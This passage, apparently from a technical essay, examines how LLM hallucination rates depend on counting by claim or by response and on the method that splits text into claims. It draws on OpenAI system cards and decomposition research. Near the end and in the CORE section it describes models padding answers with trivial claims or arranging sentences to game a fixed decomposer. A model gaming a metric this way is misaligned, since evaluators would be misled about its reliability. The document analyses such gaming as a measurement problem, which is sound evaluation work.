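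These correlations measure how well AGSC scores whole answers, but its rule for skipping sentences is less suited to finding individual errors. An invented detail that no fresh answer mentions could easily look neutral, with almost no gap between the entailment and contradiction probabilities. AGSC would then give it no score, whereas claim-response entailment would give it low confidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that AGSC may skip hallucinated content when the entailment model misjudges a sentence, especially in medical and legal texts.

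## How far the hallucination rate moves with the unit

OpenAI's chart puts o3's error rate at 12.7 per cent by claim and 22.0 per cent by response. The chart also covers three other models, and all were tested on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
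|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last two models change places. By claim, o3 makes slightly fewer errors than GPT-4o, but by response it does slightly worse.

The change of unit may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the second rate also leaves out minor errors. o3 makes about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8 (the number of correct claims divided by the share that are correct). The extra claims give o3 more chances to make an error, which could be enough to reverse the order. But the order would also reverse if o3's errors were more often major. Both gaps are small, and the chart gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so chance could explain the reversal too.

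The unit also affects how much the newer models seem to have improved. The share of claims that were incorrect was 65 per cent lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, while the share of responses with a major error was 78 per cent lower. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the corresponding reductions were 26 and 44 per cent.

### Fewer faulty responses than expected

If errors were independent and every response had the average number of claims, the product rule would predict far more faulty responses than OpenAI reported.

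| Model | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

Part of the gap comes from using an average length. Suppose half of o3's responses had 2 claims and the other half had 15 or 16. The average would still be about 8.8, but independent errors would affect 56 per cent of responses instead of 70.

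Errors also cluster in a few responses, which leaves more of the others clean than an even spread would. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses by three AI tools to questions about documents and found hallucinations in 12. The faulty responses averaged 4 hallucinations each for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT.

Clustering can't plausibly explain the whole gap, though. At the published rates, gpt-5-thinking makes about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. If all of them were in the 4.8 responses with a major error, each would have about seven, nearly every claim in a response of average length. It's much more likely that most of the incorrect claims were minor errors in other responses, which the second rate doesn't count.

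A study of legal question answering supports this explanation, because it counted a claim as hallucinated, however minor, if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that retrieve legal passages and then have a language model write an answer. The test had 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code.

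The published counts allow the same calculation for all eight systems on both sets of questions. In each of the 16 cases, the share of faulty answers was at least 60 per cent of what it would be if errors were independent. For OpenAI's four models, it was only 16 to 32 per cent. Legal answers may differ from ordinary ChatGPT traffic in other ways, but the comparison suggests that counting only major errors explains most of the gap in OpenAI's figures.

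### A reversal without a change in severity

Das and colleagues used the same labels for both rates, so severity can't explain a difference between the rates. The table compares two of their systems on the GDPR questions. Both systems used BM25, a keyword-based search method, but they used different models to write the answers. The pooled rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims, averaged over answers | Hallucinated claims, pooled | Answers with at least one |
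|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | ~3.1% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | ~2.9% | 20.1% |

In the published figures, GPT-4 has a lower hallucination rate than Mixtral when measured by claim, but a much higher one when measured by answer. The claim-level ranking, however, depends on how the claims are averaged. Das and colleagues define their rate as the share of all generated claims that are hallucinated, but they report the average of the rates for individual answers. When all claims are pooled, Mixtral has a slightly lower rate, with 43 hallucinated claims out of about 1,500, compared with 63 out of about 2,010 for GPT-4.

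If one answer makes 2 claims and another makes 18, and each contains one error, pooling the claims gives 2 errors in 20, or 10 per cent. Averaging the two answers' error rates, 50 and 5.6 per cent, gives 28 per cent, because an error in a short answer counts for much more. The pooled rate better predicts how many errors an editor will find in a given number of claims, while the average shows what share of a typical answer is wrong.

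The half-point difference between GPT-4 and Mixtral by claim could be chance. The difference by answer is less likely to be, with 46 faulty answers for GPT-4 and 30 for Mixtral. The two models were probably about equally reliable per claim, but GPT-4 wrote more claims and so had more answers with at least one error.

The hallucination rates for claims and for whole answers can differ greatly on difficult questions. Five of the civil code questions rested on a false premise, which the system was supposed to reject. Mixtral with BM25 hallucinated 24 per cent of its claims on these questions, but every answer contained at least one hallucination.

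Counting by response can hide differences too. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Gemini and ChatGPT both hallucinated in 40 per cent of responses, but Gemini averaged 1.6 hallucinations per response and ChatGPT 0.6, because Gemini's faulty responses contained more errors. The study used 10 responses from Gemini and 15 from ChatGPT, so the figures illustrate the problem but are weak evidence for ranking the tools.

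### One rate down, the other up

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, again reported both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error. A grading model with web access looked for the errors. The figures below for this test come from Marina Lyubimova's account of the card.

| Model and test | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
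|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, original chart | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, later test | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, later test | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, later test | 0.8% | 5.8% |

For GPT-5 Thinking, the claim rate fell by three-quarters while the response rate rose by half. The model may have changed, since OpenAI says it compares against the latest versions of earlier models, whose results may differ from those at launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* also mentions maximum reasoning effort and a search tool. More reasoning could explain fewer errors, but it wouldn't explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions.

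The share of responses with an error can't exceed the average number of errors per response, so the later responses must have averaged at least six or seven claims. If they averaged 7.5, as in the original chart, 100 responses would contain about 8 incorrect claims, and about 7 of the responses would have a major one. Nearly every error would then have to be major and in a separate response. In the original test, 100 responses contained 34 incorrect claims, but fewer than 5 of the responses had a major error. So either the later responses contained many more claims, or the grader treated a much larger share of errors as major, or both. OpenAI's description of the test fits any of these explanations.

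A 4.5 per cent rate in 2025 and a 1.1 per cent rate a few months later therefore don't show that the model became four times as reliable. Comparisons within the later test are safer, and in that test GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on both measures.

### When better claims barely improve responses

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported a much larger improvement by claim than by response. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's claims were 33 per cent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18 per cent less likely to contain any error.

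The gap between the per-claim and per-response improvements was even wider for the next model, GPT-5.5. Its claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

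An invented example shows how much length matters, again assuming independent errors.

| | Error rate per claim | Claims per response | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6% | 20 | 71% |
| New model, same length | 4% | 20 | 56% |
| New model, longer responses | 4% | 30 | 71% |

The new model makes a third fewer errors per claim. If its responses stay the same length, the share with at least one error falls by only about a fifth, because many responses that had two errors still have one. If the model also writes 50% more claims per response, that improvement almost disappears. The longer responses are better for readers who need all the extra facts, but readers who wanted a short answer have more to check for no benefit.

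The GPT-5.5 result is also ambiguously worded. Claims can be "23 per cent more likely to be correct" only if no more than 81 per cent were correct before, or the new share would exceed 100 per cent. That is possible on prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them, but OpenAI may have meant that 23 per cent fewer claims were false. thezvi points out that such prompts should also give any new model a small advantage, because they were chosen for its predecessors' mistakes.

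### What OpenAI's newer cards report

OpenAI has changed both the unit and the prompts several times since GPT-5.

| Release | By claim | By response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | Major errors | ChatGPT traffic |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | Major errors | Representative of ChatGPT traffic |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Relative change | Relative change, any error | Flagged by users |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | No | Any error | Flagged by users |
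| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Yes | Any error | Factuality-heavy, flagged by users, and high-stakes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Any error | Flagged by users |

Dropping the word "major" removes one judgement from the grader's task and makes the two rates easier to compare. It also makes the response rate a stricter measure, because a slightly wrong date now counts as much as an invented court case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

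OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card also measure whether a model repeats the specific error that a user flagged. The user's complaint fixes the claim in advance, so nobody has to split the answer into claims, and a longer answer doesn't automatically give the model more chances to fail. However, this measure misses any new errors the model makes while avoiding the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall.

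Even when a card measures both claims and responses, it isn't always clear which unit a figure refers to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, reports that the updated Sol reduced "factual error rates" by roughly 60 per cent compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of prompts, but that sentence doesn't specify whether the rates are for claims or responses. An earlier chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, gives gpt-5-thinking rates of 0.7 to 1.0 per cent on prompts from LongFact and FActScore without stating the unit. If 1 per cent of claims are wrong and each response has 7.5 claims, as many as 7.5 per cent of responses could contain an error.

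### What counts as wrong, and out of how many

Evaluators have to decide how to count claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. Song and colleagues checked 320 claims. Counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination gives a rate of 45 per cent. Counting only contradicted claims gives 3 per cent, or 5 per cent if claims the evidence doesn't settle are also removed from the denominator. The highest rate is about sixteen times the lowest, although all three use the same unit and labels.

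Das and colleagues also report strict rates, which count only contradicted claims. These claims are a subset of the errors counted in the ordinary rate, so the strict rate should never be higher. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict claim rate is 6.1 per cent and the ordinary rate is 1.2 per cent. This discrepancy needs an explanation before anyone relies on the strict figures.

The grader's mistakes can affect the hallucination rate as much as these choices. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 instances flagged as hallucinations confirmed only 284. Another 235 were errors by the automatic verifier, and the rest came from differences between sources or versions. Counting every flag would have more than doubled the rate based on confirmed hallucinations. The audit covered only flagged instances,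 so it can't show how many hallucinations the verifier missed.

The verifier's reliability also depended on the unit. True hallucinations made up 47 per cent of its flags when counted by instance, but only 37 per cent when the flags were grouped into the audit's 160 rows. The share was higher by instance because true hallucinations were more common among rows that all four versions of the system had triggered, and counting by instance gives those rows more weight.

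The confirmed errors also varied in importance. About two-thirds of the rows with true hallucinations had a wrong numerical threshold or misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Fabricated attributions, described in the study as the most clinically dangerous kind, made up only 10 per cent. A rate that weights every error equally would hardly change if a new model stopped fabricating attributions.

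Counting refusals as responses lowers the error rate per response but doesn't change the pooled claim rate, because a refusal contains no factual claims. If the evaluator instead calculates a claim error rate for each response and averages them, a refusal's rate is undefined, since it has zero errors out of zero claims. Leaving refusals out gives the average for attempted answers, while scoring them as zero rewards the model for declining.

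### Correcting for short answers

A model can also reduce its error rate by answering briefly. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, deducts points for both hallucinations and omissions, with heavier penalties for hallucinations. The four models that hallucinated in the fewest answers did so in 6 or 7 out of 15. All but Grok 4 scored lower overall, mostly because they left information out. OpenAI's o3 was among the best overall despite hallucinating in 10 of its 15 answers.

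Short answers aren't necessarily more accurate, but they have less room to be partly right. On the Arabic questions in *HalluScore* (2026), Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet averaged over 20 words per answer and tended to have more partly wrong answers than GPT-5 and o3, which averaged 5 to 8. Of these four models, o3 gave the shortest answers but had a factual hallucination rate above 80 per cent, while GPT-5 had the lowest rate of all the models tested, 25 per cent.

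F1@K is a remedy that doesn't need a checklist for each question. It combines the share of correct claims with whether there are enough of them. The table applies the F1@K formula to the averages in OpenAI's original chart. The results are only approximate, because a proper calculation scores each response separately, so extra facts in one response can't make up for missing facts in another.

| Model | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
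|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

When five correct claims are enough (a K of 5), the models rank in order of their error rates. With a K of 10, gpt-5-main drops from second place to last because it provides fewer correct claims, although its error rate is lower than those of o3 and GPT-4o by both claim and response. With a K of 20, o3 ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking despite making almost three times as many errors per claim.

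To penalise short answers, F1@K therefore has to assume how many correct claims a good answer should contain. A K of 20 might suit a request for a full biography of Marie Curie, but someone who asks when she died needs only one correct claim. ChatGPT traffic contains both kinds of request, so using a single K for all of it would penalise some answers that are as short as the user wanted.

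## Whether claims can be counted independently of the method that splits them

Factual precision and F1@K both depend on how many claims a decomposer produces. So far the Curie answer has had four correct claims out of five, but a decomposer that keeps "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934" as one claim would produce three correct claims out of four.

| Claims the decomposer extracts | Right | Factual precision |
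|---|---|---|
| One each for her birth, prizes and death | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Birthplace and birth year separately, one for her death | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Every place and year separately | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| The same five, plus "Marie Curie was born", "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Marie Curie died" | 7 of 8 | 88% |

The text contains the same single error in every row, but the model's measured calibration also changes with the split. If the merged claim about her death gets a confidence of 0.63 (0.70 times 0.90), the four claims in the second row have a mean confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.75, so the model looks overconfident by 0.14, compared with 0.11 for five claims.

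If a decomposer merges claims in pairs, the error rate stays the same when wrong claims are always paired with each other and doubles when each wrong claim is paired with a right one. The 4.5 per cent error rate that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking could therefore have been anywhere from 4.5 to 9 per cent with claims twice as large.

People don't agree on the count either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT extracted more in 48 of them. On the other 211 sentences, the counts matched and the wording was very similar. Harder texts are more difficult to split consistently. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), Schmidt, Keim and Dennig wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, with rules for pronouns, conditions and conjunctions. After several revisions, human annotators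 and language models still disagreed about how finely to split. Only three documents were annotated by more than one person, and by just two people, so this is weak evidence about people in general. But the researchers identify a real conflict between keeping claims short and making each one understandable by itself.

### Seven decomposers, one set of biographies

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the decomposer matters in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They varied the decomposer while keeping the texts and the automatic checker fixed. The texts were the biographies released with FActScore, 500 from each of 12 language models.

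Six of the seven set-ups prompt a language model with examples of split sentences. Two use FActScore's prompt, one with its usual eight examples and one with fewer. A third adds an instruction to split as much as possible, a fourth takes its examples from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, and a fifth supplies a grammatical analysis of the sentence. For the sixth, Wanner and colleagues split the examples again by hand, following Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism, so that each claim gives either one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The seventh set-up, PredPatt, uses rules to extract claims from the grammar of the sentence, and a language model then makes them readable.

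| Decomposer | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| "As much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE examples | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

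The number of claims more than doubles between the WiCE and Russell-inspired prompts, yet the FActScore is the same. Across the six prompted set-ups, the score varies by only 2.3 percentage points. PredPatt is the outlier because it produced claims that were not in the biographies and that Wikipedia is unlikely to support. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about two degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

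So finer splitting doesn't always raise the score the way it does for the Curie answer. One possible reason is that these models often got everything in a sentence wrong, so splitting it would produce only false claims. Small claims may also lose context that the checker needs. The FActScore figures also include a penalty for short texts, which could lower the score of a decomposer that finds few claims. The score may be less stable for newer models, which make fewer errors and surround them with more correct detail.

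DecompScore is Wanner and colleagues' measure of the decomposer itself. It is the average number of claims per passage that are supported by the sentence they came from. For a set of passages $D$, where $\mathcal{A}_y$ contains the claims extracted from passage $y$,

$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{y \in D}\ \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by its source sentence}]$$

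The checker sees only the source sentence, not Wikipedia, so a false claim counts as long as the model made it. Wanner and colleagues prefer the decomposer with the highest DecompScore, provided that reading its output confirms that the claims are small and cover everything. They regard the FActScore it produces as the best estimate of the text's true precision.

The proviso matters because DecompScore is a count with no upper limit. The eight-claim split of the Curie answer scores 8 and the five-claim split scores 5, although the three extra claims add no information. The measure detects invented claims and rises with coverage, but further redundant claims, such as "Marie Curie won at least one prize", would also raise it.

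A simpler recommendation from the same study is to discard any claim that its source sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's prompt, this removed an average of 0.6 of ChatGPT's 33 claims per biography but raised its score from 52.2 to 59.9 per cent. Removals spread evenly across the biographies could have raised the score by only about a point. Much of the rise probably came from refusals, which the data included. A refusal contains no facts about the person, so if the filter removes every claim extracted from it, the refusal no longer lowers the average.

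### Claims that add nothing

A model can also exploit the count by repeating obvious facts in different words. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for such facts about the footballer Adil Rami, and it replied that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. They found that models trained to write like this can easily get over 80 per cent factual precision while conveying almost nothing.

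Padding would also improve the results of a confidence test. Adding five obvious claims to the Curie answer, all correct and scored at 0.99, would raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 and mean confidence from 0.91 to 0.95. The apparent overconfidence would fall by more than half with no change in the model's knowledge of Curie.

Core, the remedy that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues propose, sits between the decomposer and the verifier and selects which claims to count. It gives each claim $c$ a weight for how informative it is:

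$$w(c) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\bigl(-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "Marie Curie is a person", and a language model estimates the probability $p$ of the claim given each statement. A claim that the list makes nearly certain gets a weight close to zero. Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another and at least a fixed share are faithful to the source text. Core also drops claims that follow from the list.

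In tests on biographies, obvious or repeated statements raised ordinary factual precision but not precision calculated with Core. The selection also determines how finely to split claims, as this example with invented probabilities shows.

| Claim | Probability, given that she is a person | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie exists | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Marie Curie died in Paris | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Marie Curie died in 1934 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
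| Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934 | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

The last claim implies the two above it, so Core can't count all three. It keeps the merged claim, because that claim's weight of 7.60 exceeds the separate claims' combined weight of 6.91, and the death counts as one wrong claim. If the model had given the merged claim a probability of 0.002, its weight would have been 6.21, and Core would have kept the separate claims, one right and one wrong. Core removes padding, but its count still depends on a model, since small changes in estimated probabilities can change the Curie answer's score between three out of four and four out of five.

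### Whether smaller claims get better labels

If one size of claim reliably produced the most accurate labels, that would be a reason to prefer it. Researchers usually test this by splitting a claim, checking the parts and combining the verdicts into a single verdict on the original claim.

*MiniCheck* (2024) reports one such test, in which a claim passed only if a document supported all its parts. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, and it cost two to four times as much. As with TriQua, a checker that wrongly rejected one part rejected the whole claim.

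The effect of splitting seems to depend on how strong the verifier is. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones because it gives them simpler claims, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025). *CREDENCE* summarizes the same work as showing that aggressive splitting can also do harm by fragmenting a claim too much.

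Lu and colleagues looked for the best claim size for each verifier. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and one with four has atomicity 2. They then measured the verifier's certainty about its verdict, not the confidence of the model that wrote the text, as the gap between the verifier's probabilities for "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most certain about claims with one fact, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama about claims with two, and a small T5 model trained for the task about claims with four.

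They next trained a small controller to keep splitting a claim as long as this made the verifier more certain. On claims from Perplexity AI with two or four facts, accuracy rose by 0.12 on average compared with existing decomposers. On claims from ChatGPT, accuracy didn't improve overall. For those with four facts, the controller produced the most certain verdicts, but accuracy with retrieved evidence was only 0.65, against 0.81 to 0.89 for the other decomposers. A verifier's certainty is therefore a risky guide to claim size. Even where the method works, the number of claims in a text depends on which verifier checks it.

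Verification can also go wrong when claims are left too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), another paper on fitting the decomposer to the verifier, describes a recurring error in which the verifier accepted a claim with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them.

### Evidence for each part

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier results conflict because researchers paired claims with evidence in different ways. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each original rumour was true or false. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "true" and "false" so that the rarer label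 counts equally.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

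Splitting with matched evidence raised macro-F1 by 0.06, but the model had also been told which parts were true. Without those labels, splitting with matched evidence did slightly worse than not splitting. An automatic system has to predict the labels, and when Qwen3-14B predicted them, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence.

For MMM-Fact, a fact-checking dataset covering many subjects, the researchers had neither labels nor matched evidence for the sub-claims, and splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Splitting made no significant difference on a smaller set of COVID-19 claims. These results support splitting only when someone can find the right evidence for each part and judge the parts reliably, which is much of the work that splitting was meant to make easier.

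*CREDENCE* reports much larger effects in both directions. The table gives the accuracy of one checker, built on Qwen3-8B, on five public fact-checking datasets.

| Dataset | No splitting | FActScore-style splitting | CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| PubHealth | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51% | 58% | 67% |
| SciFact | 54% | 75% | 80% |
| CovidFact | 69% | 49% | 71% |

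The same FActScore-style prompt raised the score by 21 points on SciFact and lowered it by 20 on CovidFact. CREDENCE's own splitting never did worse than leaving claims whole, but its gains are hard to interpret. The paper first says that the majority of the sub-claims decides the verdict, and later that a single refuted sub-claim refutes the whole claim. The second rule makes "refuted" a more common verdict. SciFact has 124 refuted claims and 64 supported ones, so a checker that rejected everything would score 66 per cent, better than the result without splitting.

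### What a test of the decomposer can settle

One response is to test decomposers and use the best. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose three tests in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* and use them to evaluate their own decomposer, Claimify.

- **Entailment:** if the source text is true, every extracted claim must be true.
- **Coverage:** the claims must include all the checkable information in the text and leave out what can't be checked.
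- **Decontextualisation:** a claim must keep enough context to get the right verdict.

The third test uses an experiment, rather than an annotator's impression, to check whether a claim has lost too much context. Suppose a text says that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, and a decomposer extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". The evaluator writes a second version with all the missing context, searches for evidence for each version, and compares the verdicts. If Smith opposes regulation in healthcare, the short version may be judged false and the full one true, which would show that the short version has lost too much context. A claim that says only that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's favour would pass, because that court could only be the US Supreme Court.

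Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately do not test whether claims are small enough, because splitting "lacks a clear endpoint". The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but a decomposer could split these further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

The four-claim and five-claim splits of the Curie answer both pass all three tests. Every claim follows from the text, nothing is missing, and each claim makes sense alone. The tests can therefore show that a decomposer is bad, but two decomposers that pass all three can still produce different scores for the same answer, in this case 75 and 80 per cent correct.

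Claimify also drops a whole sentence when the context doesn't settle what part of it means, even if the rest is clear. The verifier then doesn't have to guess, but the denominator shrinks, so a model that writes ambiguously is scored on fewer claims.

CREDENCE does use grammar to define an endpoint for splitting. Its checker flags a claim if, for example, it joins two clauses that each have their own subject and verb. By this rule, "She won two Nobel Prizes and died in Paris in 1934" passes as a single claim, because its two verbs share a subject. The decomposer is prompted to split at "and", so it would probably separate the prizes from the death, but the checker wouldn't require it. The rule also doesn't separate "in Paris" from "in 1934".

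The evidence that *CREDENCE* splits text well is also limited. Two of its three benchmarks contain reference splits made by rule, and one of those two uses the same logic as the system's own repairs. Its new quality measure agreed with the majority human preference on 45 of 82 pairs, while an older measure agreed on 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Mistakes by a good decomposer may matter less than the choice of claim size. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 split passages. Eleven had problems, including five with slight shifts in meaning, three with incomplete splits and two with unresolved references. Correcting them changed the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. The review corrected only one decomposer's mistakes, so it doesn't show how much a different way of splitting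 would have changed the scores.

### Hot, rainy and windy

The problem of finding a natural smallest claim is older than language models. Karl Popper wanted to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and an obvious method is to count how many elementary statements each gets right. In *Popper's Qualitative Theory of Verisimilitude* (1974), David Miller argued that the result depends on which statements one treats as elementary.

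Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast says it will be cold, dry and still, and another says cold, rainy and windy. The second looks better because it gets two details right instead of none.

A different vocabulary can describe the same weather. In this vocabulary, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

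| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Right | Hot | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Cold, dry and still | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 |

The ranking reverses, though each forecast still describes the same weather as before. Logic alone doesn't make either vocabulary more basic. We can define "Minnesotan" in terms of hot and rainy, but a speaker of the other language could define "rainy" as weather that is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

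Miller's argument proves that no purely logical rule can identify the true atomic claims of a language model's text. It doesn't prove that counts are arbitrary in practice, since decomposers write ordinary English and nobody checks claims that use contrived predicates like "Minnesotan". Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, also rejects the argument's requirement that judgments of closeness to the truth survive translation from one vocabulary to another, and *Verisimilitude Vindicated* judges closeness relative to a chosen set of basic concepts.

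Ordinary English can still produce the same effect, because some everyday facts determine one another. Curie's birth and death years give her age at death, and her birth year and age at death give her death year, in both cases to within a year. Two models might both believe that she lived from 1876 to 1943, when the correct years are 1867 and 1934.

- One writes that she was born in 1876 and died in 1943. Both claims are wrong.
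- The other writes that she was born in 1876 and died at the age of 66. She did die at 66, so one of its two claims is right.

The models have the same false beliefs, but one scores 0 and the other 50 per cent because their answers are worded differently. In both cases the decomposer correctly followed the wording, which came from the model being tested.

### Using one fixed decomposer

The practical reply is that evaluators don't need the true number of claims. They can publish one decomposer, use it on every model and compare the results. Another decomposer could give different counts but rank the models the same way, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers but agree on which of two days was warmer.

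Wanner and colleagues report a score for each of the 12 models under each decomposer, so the resulting rankings can be compared. Four of the six prompted set-ups put all 12 models in the same order. With fewer examples, FActScore's prompt swaps one pair of adjacent models, and the WiCE prompt swaps two pairs. The choice among reasonable prompts therefore hardly affected the ranking of models whose scores were well apart.

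The size of the gaps was less stable, and with PredPatt the top of the table changed.

| Decomposer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-inspired examples | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| FActScore prompt | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% |
| WiCE examples | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| PredPatt | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% |

GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B was 7 points with the first decomposer and 12 with the third, but with PredPatt GPT-4 came last, behind both ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Using the same decomposer for every model does not ensure a fair comparison, because it can make more mistakes on one model's writing than on another's. Of the claims PredPatt extracted from GPT-4's biographies, 83 per cent were faithful to the text, compared with 94 per cent for Alpaca 65B. After Wanner and colleagues removed the unfaithful claims, GPT-4 moved back ahead of Alpaca 65B by 4 points, though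 it stayed slightly behind ChatGPT. Anyone who relies on a fixed decomposer should therefore check its faithfulness separately for each model.

A decomposer stays fixed only if both its prompt and the language model that runs it stay the same. Wanner and colleagues ran FActScore's published prompt with a cheaper model than the original. Their scores for the 12 models correlated at 0.98 with the published ones, but Vicuna 13B's score fell from 40.7 to 34.1 per cent and ChatGPT's from 60.4 to 52.2. Refusals may account for part of ChatGPT's drop.

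If developers train models to score well with a fixed decomposer, the models can learn to pad their answers with safe claims, or to put doubtful details together in one claim and safe ones in separate claims. Core removes much of the padding, but it wouldn't stop a model from arranging its sentences to suit the decomposer.

If we counted errors per answer instead of the share of wrong claims, padding an answer would no longer improve its score. The Curie answer has one error under all four splits in the first table. But this works only when errors are rare. In the biographies that Wanner and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of claims were unsupported. Splitting them with the WiCE prompt would give roughly 14 errors per biography, and the Russell-inspired prompt would give 29, although the two prompts gave the same FActScore.

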